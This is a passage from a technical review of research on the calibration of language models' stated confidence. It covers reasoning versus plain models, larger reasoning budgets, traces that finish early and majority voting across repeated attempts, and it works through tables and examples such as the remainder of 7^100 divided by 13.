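| Reasoning or plain model | Yoon and colleagues | Two of six question sets | Mostly better |
| Reasoning or plain model | Welch and colleagues | Problems with images | Depends on the measure |
| Larger budgets | Mei and colleagues | Some abstract algebra | Better on average, worse on some sets |
| Larger budgets | Lacombe and colleagues | None | Worse |
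| Larger budgets | Hiremath and Hiremath | Short puzzles | Inconsistent figures |
| Long or short traces | Zhou and colleagues | MATH-500 | Accuracy only |
| Points of one trace | Yoon and colleagues | None | Better |
| Points of one trace | Welch and colleagues | Problems with images | Answer probability rises for right and wrong answers alike |
| Points of one trace | Zhou and colleagues | MATH-500, OlympiadBench | Accuracy only |
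| Before and after solving | Kale | 500 questions | Better on mathematics, mixed elsewhere |

### Reasoning models against plain ones

Yoon and colleagues paired six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, reviewed its own thinking and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). The questions came in six sets of 1,000. Two sets tested trivia, and the other four were the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of the multiple-choice benchmarks SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

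Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning model was better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart on every measure in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. That count is slightly too high, because their full results include a fourth exception. On the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a higher ECE (0.105) than its counterpart (0.094). The main results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical to the last digit. One set is probably a copying error, which would leave results for five models instead of six.

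Higher accuracy can't explain the improvement on the trivia questions. On one trivia set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than the plain GLM-4, yet its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.72 against 0.64). On mathematics, reasoning also raises accuracy, which by itself lowers an overconfident model's ECE.

One way to allow for this is to compare each Brier score with a(1 − a), the score a model with accuracy a would get if it always reported a as its confidence. The last column below shows this comparison for the mathematical part of SuperGPQA.

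| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier for a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (plain) | 48.5% | 0.230 | 0.295 | 0.250 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.2% | 0.115 | 0.218 | 0.242 |
| GLM-4 (plain) | 60.9% | 0.208 | 0.256 | 0.238 |
| GLM-Z1 | 66.9% | 0.112 | 0.216 | 0.221 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (plain) | 34.3% | 0.336 | 0.345 | 0.225 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 57.1% | 0.205 | 0.261 | 0.245 |

All three non-reasoning models scored worse than they would have by reporting the same confidence for every question. Among the reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and GLM-Z1 scored better than such a constant report, and EXAONE-Deep came close to it. The reasoning models' confidence therefore improved by more than their higher accuracy explains. On the easier mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, the reasoning models in the Qwen2.5 and GLM families had almost the same margin over a constant report as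 the non-reasoning models, so most of the improvement in their Brier scores came from getting more answers right.

GLM-4's confidence separated correct from incorrect answers better than GLM-Z1's on both mathematical sets, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.63 on SuperGPQA. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the answer options. A non-reasoning model usually reports 95% confidence, but if its result isn't among the options, it picks the closest one and reports 85%. These two levels are enough to separate correct from incorrect answers fairly well. AIME problems have no options, so the model doesn't get this hint that its result is wrong.

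Welch and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion, which mainly concerned answer probability. They ran four vision-language models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They measured stated confidence by asking each model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The table shows ECE on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images.

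| Model | Answer probability, no reasoning | Answer probability, reasoning | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Stated confidence, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.397 | 0.513 | 0.585 | 0.440 |
| InternVL3-9B | 0.047 | 0.200 | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.214 | 0.224 | 0.326 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.218 | 0.130 |

With reasoning, answer probability became worse calibrated in every model, while stated confidence became better calibrated, though only barely in InternVL3-9B. The choice of confidence measure alone can therefore reverse the conclusion. It also explains much of the apparent conflict with Yoon and colleagues, who measured stated confidence. The better calibration of stated confidence probably came partly from higher accuracy, which rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points in the three models other than InternVL3-9B.

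Stated confidence did not improve in every respect. Welch and colleagues also compared the plain Qwen3-VL-8B with a version trained to reason, scoring how well stated confidence and answer probability each ranked right answers above wrong ones (0 is random, 1 is perfect). On MathVista, the score for stated confidence fell from 0.47 in the plain model to 0.29 in the reasoning model, and the score for answer probability fell from 0.43 to 0.01.

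### What changes as the trace unfolds

To test which parts of a trace matter, Yoon and colleagues removed one component at a time from traces that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had written on trivia questions. GPT-4.1 rewrote the traces where deleting text was not enough. The researchers then asked the model again for its answer and confidence. These are the results on TriviaQA.

| Trace given to the model | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
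|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the review of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Accuracy stayed between 69.7% and 73.1%, so most of the differences come from confidence. Without alternatives and backtracking, ECE was about as bad as with no trace. With the hedges removed, the model almost always reported either 65% or 95% confidence, which was too high on average but separated right answers from wrong ones well.

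GPT-4.1 removed the alternatives by keeping only text that supported the final answer. The test therefore shows that a one-sided argument makes the tested model overconfident. It is also evidence that the model's stated confidence depends on the content of its trace. Yang and colleagues found much less dependence in vision-language models, whose confidence barely changed on average when the researchers hid the trace.

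Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when Yoon and colleagues put three example reasoning traces in the prompt. GLM-4's expected calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. But when they added "Wait" to the end of a reasoning model's finished trace and made the model continue, calibration did not reliably improve. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the amount.

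They then cut each trace at every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level at each point. For reasoning models, ECE, Brier score and AUROC mostly improved steadily along the trace. Non-reasoning models usually showed no clear trend, though their calibration sometimes worsened.

This is the most direct evidence that calibration improves during reasoning, but it comes only from trivia questions. The researchers chose trivia because a model can answer such questions about equally well at any point in its reasoning. In mathematics, the trial answer usually starts as a guess, and this alone can make calibration appear to improve. In the 7¹⁰⁰ example, an immediate guess is right 8% of the time and a full attempt 60% of the time. A model that reported 90% confidence throughout would be 82 points too confident at the start and 30 points too confident at the end.

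Welch and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista. At each point in a reasoning trace, they computed the probability that the model would give its eventual final answer if it had to answer immediately, then subtracted the probability of that answer without any reasoning. The increase was nearly the same for right and wrong final answers throughout the trace.

We should expect some increase with this method because it tracks the answer the model eventually chose. If a model makes the slip that leads to 8, the probability of 8 starts low and is close to 100% once the calculation is finished. If the model reaches 9 instead, the probability of 9 rises in the same way. The similarity between the two curves is more informative than the increase, because it shows that the growth in answer probability hardly depends on whether the answer is right. A high value late in a trace therefore mainly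 shows that the model has settled on an answer.

Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning, meaning that the reasoning makes the answer predictable before the model writes it. To test this explanation, they masked every mention of the final answer in the trace and recalculated the answer's probability. On OK-VQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about images, masking raised ranking quality from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 measured without reasoning. On MathVista, masking raised it only from 0.12 to 0.20, compared with 0.52 without reasoning. Mathematical working can make an answer predictable without stating it. For example, anyone who reads "2,401 = 184 × 13 +" can fill in the 9.

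### One model with larger budgets

Mei and colleagues asked four reasoning models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Reported confidence was typically above 85%, even when the answer was wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini were the most overconfident, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best calibrated overall. Across the five question sets, Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) and accuracy had a correlation of −1, as would happen if its confidence were high and almost constant.

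Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They conclude that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but their average results show calibration improving along with accuracy. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. Neither changed much on StrategyQA, where the models already did well. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

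The researchers also looked at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero by selection, so ECE equals the model's average confidence. From low to high effort, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

A model can become more confident on questions it keeps getting wrong without becoming miscalibrated. Suppose a model gets 50% of all questions right at low effort and 80% at high effort, and reports those figures as its confidence on every question. It is perfectly calibrated at both levels of effort, even though its confidence on the questions it gets wrong both times rises from 50% to 80%.

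Mei and colleagues also measured accuracy among all answers given with similar confidence. With more effort, a larger share of answers had a reported confidence of 85% to 100%, and accuracy among those reported at 90% to 95% fell. This is better evidence of growing overconfidence, but it pools all five question sets, and the only questions specifically about mathematics are in the abstract algebra part of MMLU.

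Mei and colleagues tested whether criticism reduces overconfidence by giving the model's reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the model and telling it to look for flaws before rating the answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Lacombe and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets consistently worsened calibration. Their models had to judge how confident experts were about claims on climate and health, and were right 48.7% of the time. When the models could search for evidence, accuracy reached 89.3%. The models mostly lacked information, which longer reasoning could not supply. The same limitation applies to SimpleQA, where a model that has never learned a date can't work it out by reasoning.

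Neither Mei and colleagues nor Lacombe and colleagues tested competition mathematics, but a competition problem contains everything a solver needs apart from general mathematical knowledge. Larger reasoning budgets should therefore affect calibration on these problems more as they did on GPQA, where models found more correct answers with extra reasoning and became better calibrated. This may not hold for problems too hard for the model at any budget, where extra reasoning could raise confidence without raising accuracy.

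How a model learned to report confidence also affects its calibration at a given token budget. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two versions of a model trained to report calibrated confidence, one of which had an added fine-tuning stage. The added stage lowered ECE at every budget, including from 0.227 to 0.110 at 10,000 tokens. Accuracy stayed about the same.

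### The calibration-drift argument

Hiremath and Hiremath offer a theoretical reason to expect overconfidence from long reasoning. They argue that ECE first falls as the budget grows and then rises again past some critical point. Their model of reasoning has four premises:

1. The model settles on a hypothesis in the first few tokens of its trace.
2. Each later token depends on that hypothesis, so text that supports it becomes more likely as the trace grows.
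3. Stated confidence rises with the share of the text that supports the hypothesis.
4. The answer is correct only if the first hypothesis was correct, and further reasoning does not change this.

From these premises, they conclude that confidence grows with the budget while accuracy stays the same, so the overconfidence gap (average confidence minus accuracy) widens.

The fourth premise, that correctness is fixed at the start, already contains much of this conclusion. If accuracy can't change, any rise in confidence must widen the gap between the two. The first three premises explain why confidence might rise, but the main dispute is whether further reasoning also corrects mistakes, and the fourth premise rules that out. This premise also conflicts with Hiremath and Hiremath's explanation of the early fall in ECE, which is that a little reasoning corrects surface errors. They concede that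 real models can revise a hypothesis partway through, and that this is part of the reason accuracy rose in their own experiment.

Even if all four premises hold, a rise in confidence doesn't always make calibration worse. Suppose the first hypothesis is right 70% of the time and confidence rises from 50% to 70% and then to 90%. The model is underconfident at 50%, calibrated at 70%, and overconfident at 90%. The argument therefore also requires confidence to rise above accuracy.

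Cheng and colleagues found that most traces stick to one proposed answer, which partly supports the first premise, although that answer may come long after the first few tokens. They also found that confidence rose little in traces that ended in a wrong answer, which counts against the idea that confidence keeps growing as a model elaborates a mistaken hypothesis.

Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary chat model, on 47 trick questions and varied the amount of reasoning through the prompt. In one question, a frog climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slides back 2 metres each night, and the model has to work out how many days the frog needs to reach the top. The answer is 8, because on the eighth day the frog reaches the top before it can slide back, but 10 is a tempting mistake. Average confidence in the table is the sum of the reported accuracy and the reported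 gap.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

Confidence was close to 100% from the start, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was half as large with heavy reasoning as with none. This reduction is the opposite of what the argument predicts for long reasoning. Hiremath and Hiremath emphasize that ECE was highest with light reasoning, but their ECE figures must be wrong if the gaps are correct. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in the overall gap but not in ECE, so ECE can never be smaller than the gap, and without reasoning it would have to be at least 0.493.

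Only 574 of the 1,368 replies, or 42%, had an answer and a confidence that the researchers could score. Low-confidence replies may be more likely to express doubt in words than as a number, so the scored replies may overstate confidence. The proportion of usable replies could also vary with the amount of reasoning. The researchers ran the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning, so its results don't test the argument.

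### Commercial models before and after solving

Kale tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 500 questions from Mathematics Stack Exchange, and on logic puzzles and trivia. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a question without attempting it. It then answered the question in response to a separate prompt. Finally, it saw the question with its own answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

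| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude were both better calibrated on mathematics after solving the problems than before. The clearest change was in how well Claude's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, which rose from chance to an AUROC of 0.791. The changes in ECE are less certain, because the 95% intervals from before and after solving overlap for both models. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's calibration improved while Claude's became much worse. On trivia, ECE hardly changed for either model.

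Finlay and colleagues point out that a model's confidence estimates before and after solving a problem refer to different things. A model can therefore be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones afterwards simply because it has an answer to inspect, even if it has not become better at judging its own ability.

Kale also examined 200 wrong responses across tasks and found that confidence generally dropped from the first estimate to the second. When a model had invented a fact or misused a theorem, average confidence fell from 84% to 76%, which is still far too high. These results suggest that working on a problem doesn't always make a model more confident in a wrong answer.

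However, Kale limited each output to 450 tokens, while traces on AIME problems often run to 10,000 tokens or more. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about long reasoning, and the limit may have cut some solutions short. It also includes no confidence measurements from the middle of an attempt.

### Traces that finish early

Graphs of accuracy against reasoning length often show accuracy falling at large budgets. Zhou and colleagues show that this can happen even if no answer gets worse. Suppose four traces are running at 2,000 tokens and two of them finish before 3,000.

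| Trace | Trial answer at 2,000 tokens | Trial answer at 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Already finished |
| B | Correct | Already finished |
| C | Correct | Correct |
| D | Wrong | Wrong |

At 2,000 tokens, three of four running traces have a correct trial answer, so accuracy is 75%. At 3,000 tokens, only C and D are still running, and accuracy is 50%. The plotted accuracy falls by 25 points even though no answer has changed.

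For any two budgets, the change can be split exactly into two parts. Let M(T) be the accuracy of the trial answers among traces still running at budget T. For a later budget T′, let M*(T) be the accuracy at the earlier budget T of only those traces that are still running at T′. Then

M(T′) − M(T) = [M(T′) − M*(T)] + [M*(T) − M(T)]

The first bracket compares the same traces at T and T′, so it measures how their answers changed. The second compares two groups at the same budget, so it measures the effect of some traces finishing. In the example, M*(T), the accuracy of C and D at 2,000 tokens, is 50%. The change in answers contributes 50% − 50% = 0 points, and the change in the group contributes 50% − 75% = −25 points.

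Zhou and colleagues applied this to several models between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens and added up the changes over steps of 512 tokens.

| Model and problems | Total change | From changed answers | From traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
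| Qwen3.5-2B, MATH-500 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |

For the 7B model, accuracy among running traces fell by 4.4 points. The fall came entirely from traces with mostly correct answers finishing and leaving the group, which lowered accuracy by 24.4 points. Changes to the answers in traces that kept running raised it by 20.0 points (95% interval 12.6 to 27.9). With a limit of 16,384 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5B model's running traces again fell because traces finished. Changes to its answers raised accuracy by 7.9 points, but the interval included zero.

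Comparing whole traces by length can also mislead. For the 1.5B and 7B models, accuracy fell by about 9 points for every extra 512 tokens. Among traces that ended on their own, it fell by only 2.4 points for the 1.5B model and 1.1 points for the 7B model, whose interval included zero. Much of the original decline came from traces that had hit the token limit, which made up about 40% of the total and filled the groups with the longest traces.

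Difficulty can similarly explain why trace length and budget size seem to have opposite effects on confidence. Welch and colleagues found lower confidence in longer traces, even after controlling for whether the answer was correct. Mei and colleagues found higher confidence with larger budgets. Both can be true if hard problems lead to long traces and low confidence, while extra work on a given problem raises the model's confidence in its answer.

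### The same effect on calibration curves

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, but the same selection can distort a calibration curve. Suppose the model reports 75% confidence for all four traces at both budgets. At 2,000 tokens, three of the four answers are correct, so calibration is perfect. At 3,000 tokens, only one of the two remaining answers is correct, so the model appears 25 points overconfident even though its answers and confidence have not changed.

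The distortion can also make calibration appear to improve. If the model reported 50% on every trace, it would look 25 points underconfident at first and perfectly calibrated later. If it instead reported 100% on the three correct traces and 0% on the wrong one, there would be no distortion, because its confidence would already account for the difference between the traces that finish and those that continue. The effect on calibration therefore depends on how well the model's confidence reflects that difference.

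Some of the evidence above avoids this problem. Yoon and colleagues cut every trace at the same fractions of its length, so every trace is included at every point. Mei and colleagues asked the same questions at each effort level, although models failed to follow the answer format somewhat more often at higher effort. However, the rise in ECE that Zhao reports over successive steps of a solution is fully exposed to the problem.

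For competition mathematics, researchers could follow a fixed set of traces and, after a trace finishes, keep counting its last answer and confidence in the averages. They would also need to report accuracy and average confidence separately at each point, to show whether calibration changed because the model's answers improved or because its confidence changed.

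## Agreement among repeated attempts

Agreement among independent attempts can be used to select an answer as well as to measure confidence. In self-consistency, or majority voting, the final answer is the most common one, and the share of attempts that gave it is the measure of confidence.

The procedure assumes that an unsure model gives scattered answers. A problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so correct attempts should agree while mistaken ones differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the right answer can win the vote even if only 30% of attempts reach it. It cites an early result with Google's PaLM-540B, in which a vote among 40 attempts raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

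### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model works out the remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ divided by 13 eight times and gets it right three times.

| Wrong answers | The eight answers | Winner | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter | 9, 9, 9, 8, 3, 11, 5, 1 | 9 (right) | 37.5% |
| Coincide | 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 (wrong) | 62.5% |

The model is right in three of eight attempts in both rows, so the difference in outcome depends entirely on how its errors are distributed. In the first row, the five failed attempts contain five different mistakes. The vote selects the right answer, and the low agreement correctly indicates that the problem is hard for the model. In the second row, all five failed attempts drop factors of 7 thirteen at a time and end at 8, so the vote selects the wrong answer, with higher agreement than the right answer had in the first row.

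More attempts make the second case worse. If 62.5% of all attempts end at the wrong answer 8, a vote among 64 of them will nearly always choose 8, while a single attempt would be right 37.5% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes this effect in small models on hard science questions. Neither agreement nor token-level uncertainty in a few samples identified the problems on which voting would help. Althoubi cites the paper's figures for two models on the four-option questions of GPQA-Diamond, where voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the problems. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies the extreme case, in which every sample gives the same wrong answer, and finds that such errors are at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

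The attempts also have to be independent. Trial answers taken at successive points in one trace often agree, but *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that they share most of their reasoning, so one early mistake can affect all of them. Their agreement shows only that the model has not changed its answer.

### How well agreement tracks correctness

Despite these failures, agreement is often a good guide. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took one answer and counted how many of 100 further attempts matched it. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K and the easiest level of PolyMath, a multilingual set. Six of the models also answered three sets of science and general-knowledge questions.

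| Measure | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 100 attempts | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.836 |
| Token probability, whole response | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.655 |
| Answer probability | 0.147 | 0.445 | 0.622 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.635 |

The mathematics was easy for most of these models, which makes a low ECE less impressive. The Brier scores are better evidence. For the five Qwen3 models, agreement had a Brier score of 0.051 on GSM8K and 0.068 on PolyMath. Always reporting each model's average accuracy would have given about 0.078 and 0.116. Zollo and colleagues did not test competition problems as hard as AIME.

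Generating a hundred attempts per question takes too much computation for most uses, so the researchers tried to predict agreement from a single response. They had each model answer every training question twice and recorded whether the answers matched. One comparison gives little information about a question, but the share of matches across many similar questions gives their average agreement. The researchers trained a predictor on these outcomes, using the hidden state at the end of one response, and then corrected its scale on other questions. Neither step required knowing the correct answers. On mathematics the predictor had an ECE of 0.046, close to that of 100 attempts, but its AUROC over all tasks was only 0.685.

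The researchers prove that, with enough training questions, the corrected confidence is calibrated to agreement. Correctness is another matter. Let C be the predicted confidence, S the true agreement and Z the outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

More training questions shrink the first term on the right. The second term is the difference between how often answers are correct and how often the model repeats them. It stays large if the model often behaves as in the second row of the example.

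### Why base models are calibrated

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proposes a reason why the agreement among a base model's responses matches its accuracy, even though nobody trains language models for this. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the share of the largest group as the confidence. They call a model semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the largest group should be right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

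More than 650 experiments tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, in a word or a sentence, and larger models were no better calibrated than small ones.

The explanation starts from the training objective. A base model learns by reducing its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the text that actually follows. Suppose that on some group of questions the model gives its favourite answer 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Counting all other answers together, the part of the loss that depends on this split is

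−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered the favourite to 60% and raised the others in proportion, the loss would be

−0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673

The paper proves that a simple adjustment of this kind can reduce a model's loss exactly when the model is miscalibrated in this sense. It also assumes that training has already found every improvement the model can easily learn. This assumption is plausible, but proofs only partly support it.

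A model can easily make this kind of adjustment only if it can anticipate its own answers. To make "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probabilities from the first token on, so before writing anything it needs an estimate of how often it will answer "Paris". It does not need to know whether "Paris" is right. The model can readily make this estimate for a question about a capital city. In a long calculation, it usually can't predict its answer until it has done the work, so a chain of thought removes the condition that produced calibration.

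The researchers tested this by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's distribution of answers from a GSM8K question alone. Calibration was generally better in settings where the add-on predicted this distribution well. This is a correlation across a few models and answer styles, but it fits the theory.

Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often won by only a weak plurality. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts give the right answer and the other 20 give scattered wrong answers. The confidence is 60%, but answers that win this way are right nearly every time. An estimate of 60% would be accurate for one attempt picked at random, but it is too low for the winning answer because voting removes the scattered errors.

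Models trained further after the base stage were less predictable. When they reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder mathematics set. The theory doesn't cover models trained by reinforcement learning, because that training doesn't minimise log loss.

### How often wrong answers coincide

Althoubi also compared the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning on and off to measure directly whether reasoning makes a model's wrong answers to a problem vary or repeat across attempts. The comparison used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with the four Olmo and Gemma models as a wider check. Eight attempts per problem in each of eight model settings gave 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

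For a problem with n wrong attempts, of which nₐ give the wrong answer a, the chance that two wrong attempts picked at random give the same answer is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

In the example above, C is 0 when the five wrong answers all differ and 1 when all five are 8. If three were 8 and the other two were 3 and 11, C would be (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. Althoubi averages C over the problems with at least two wrong attempts.

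A model makes fewer errors with reasoning on, so its average covers fewer and probably harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on the problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The last column gives the change on these problems.

| Problems | Model size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change on shared problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | +0.084 |
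| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | +0.156 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | +0.134 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | +0.095 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | +0.135 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | too few problems |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | +0.129 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | +0.097 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | +0.124 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | +0.088 |

AMC is a family of school competitions whose best entrants go on to AIME. With reasoning on, wrong answers coincided more often in all ten comparisons, and in all nine that had enough shared problems. If the reasoning mode made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten rises would be 1 in 1,024. They are not fully independent, because both models worked on the same problems.

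The evidence is weaker for mathematics than for multiple choice. On the shared problems, the 95% intervals for all five mathematics comparisons include zero, since each comparison covers only 12 to 28 problems. The case for mathematics therefore depends on the consistent direction of the differences. The wider check on MATH-500 supports it. There, C was between 0.48 and 0.71 in the four settings with reasoning, above the threshold of 0.45 that Althoubi had fixed in advance, and between 0.30 and 0.44 in the four without, below the threshold.

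The values for multiple choice are higher partly because there are few wrong answers to choose from. On a four-option question, two wrong answers picked at random match a third of the time. For a similar reason, *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compares the agreement among wrong samples with chance baselines. But chance can't explain a rise from one mode to another when both have the same options.

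Althoubi does not establish why reasoning concentrates errors. Checking may remove random slips, which vary between attempts, and leave misreadings of the problem, which many attempts share. The comparison is also between longer and shorter working, because Qwen3-8B still wrote about 1,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem with reasoning off and 5,251 with it on.

### What this costs a vote

On MATH-500, a vote among eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors made in single attempts, both with and without reasoning, although voting should help reasoning models less if their errors coincide more often. Voting raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points in the settings with reasoning and 3.5 points in those without, but reasoning left fewer errors to correct.

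Reasoning also has an offsetting effect, because it leaves fewer problems on which a vote can easily go wrong. Althoubi counted the problems on which at most three of the eight attempts were correct. Averaged over the ten comparisons, their share fell from 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME, but only from 47.0% to 33.9% on GPQA-Diamond. These figures include problems that no attempt solved, where voting cannot help.

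On problems with one to three correct attempts, the vote chose the right answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without. Wrong attempts that give the same answer should cause this kind of drop, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10) because few problems fell in this range for models with reasoning.

Agreement also separated right from wrong answers slightly less well with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC of agreement was 0.952 with reasoning off and 0.918 with it on for MATH-500, and 0.869 and 0.805 respectively for the other four sets combined. The 32B model showed the same pattern. Agreement was still the most useful single signal in the study.

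### Weighting the votes by confidence

A vote could in principle do better by giving confident attempts more weight. In the second row of the example, the three correct attempts would win if their combined confidence exceeded that of the five wrong ones. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods. Six each used a single signal, such as a probe, answer probability or trace length, and the seventh combined all six signals. With eight model settings and five problem sets, this made 280 combinations.

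None of the weighted votes beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, only five comparisons had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

There are two likely reasons. First, when seven of eight attempts agree, only extreme weights could change the winner. Second, the weights have to distinguish between attempts at the same problem, and Bulut's results suggest that a signal can predict correctness well across problems without doing this. Althoubi tested only weighting, and only with eight attempts, so that work doesn't cover methods that discard low-confidence attempts or use much larger samples.

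The reversal in answer probability also comes from the combined method, which learned a weight for each signal. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the log-probability of the answer was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so with reasoning on, a more probable answer counted as a sign of error. For Qwen3-32B, both weights were negative (−0.080 and −0.379), so the sign did not reverse. These weights describe what answer probability adds once agreement and the other signals are known, and they come from one fit per model, without uncertainty intervals. They don't by themselves show that wrong answers have higher probabilities than right ones.

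Combining the signals did not help much in ranking answers either. On the four problem sets that Althoubi had not used for fitting, the combination's average AUROC was the same as that of agreement alone. The combination's probabilities transferred poorly between model families. A combination fitted on Gemma models ranked Olmo's answers almost as well as one fitted on Olmo (AUROC 0.84 against 0.87), but its ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the one fitted on Olmo.

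### Forcing a model to continue

Althoubi let each model stop on its own. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, forced three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to continue. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced it with "Wait". After each replacement they sampled several answers and calculated their entropy, which is about 3.0 for an even spread over 20 different answers.

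These are the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500.

| Average reasoning length | Entropy of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,657 tokens (natural end) | 0.02 | 83.2% |
| 4,983 tokens | 0.12 | about 1.5 points higher |
| 16,109 tokens | 3.0 | 78.3% |

On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% and then fell to 70.3%. In one example, the model correctly calculated a $70,000 profit from renovating a house, but answered −10,000 after about 12,000 tokens of forced reasoning.

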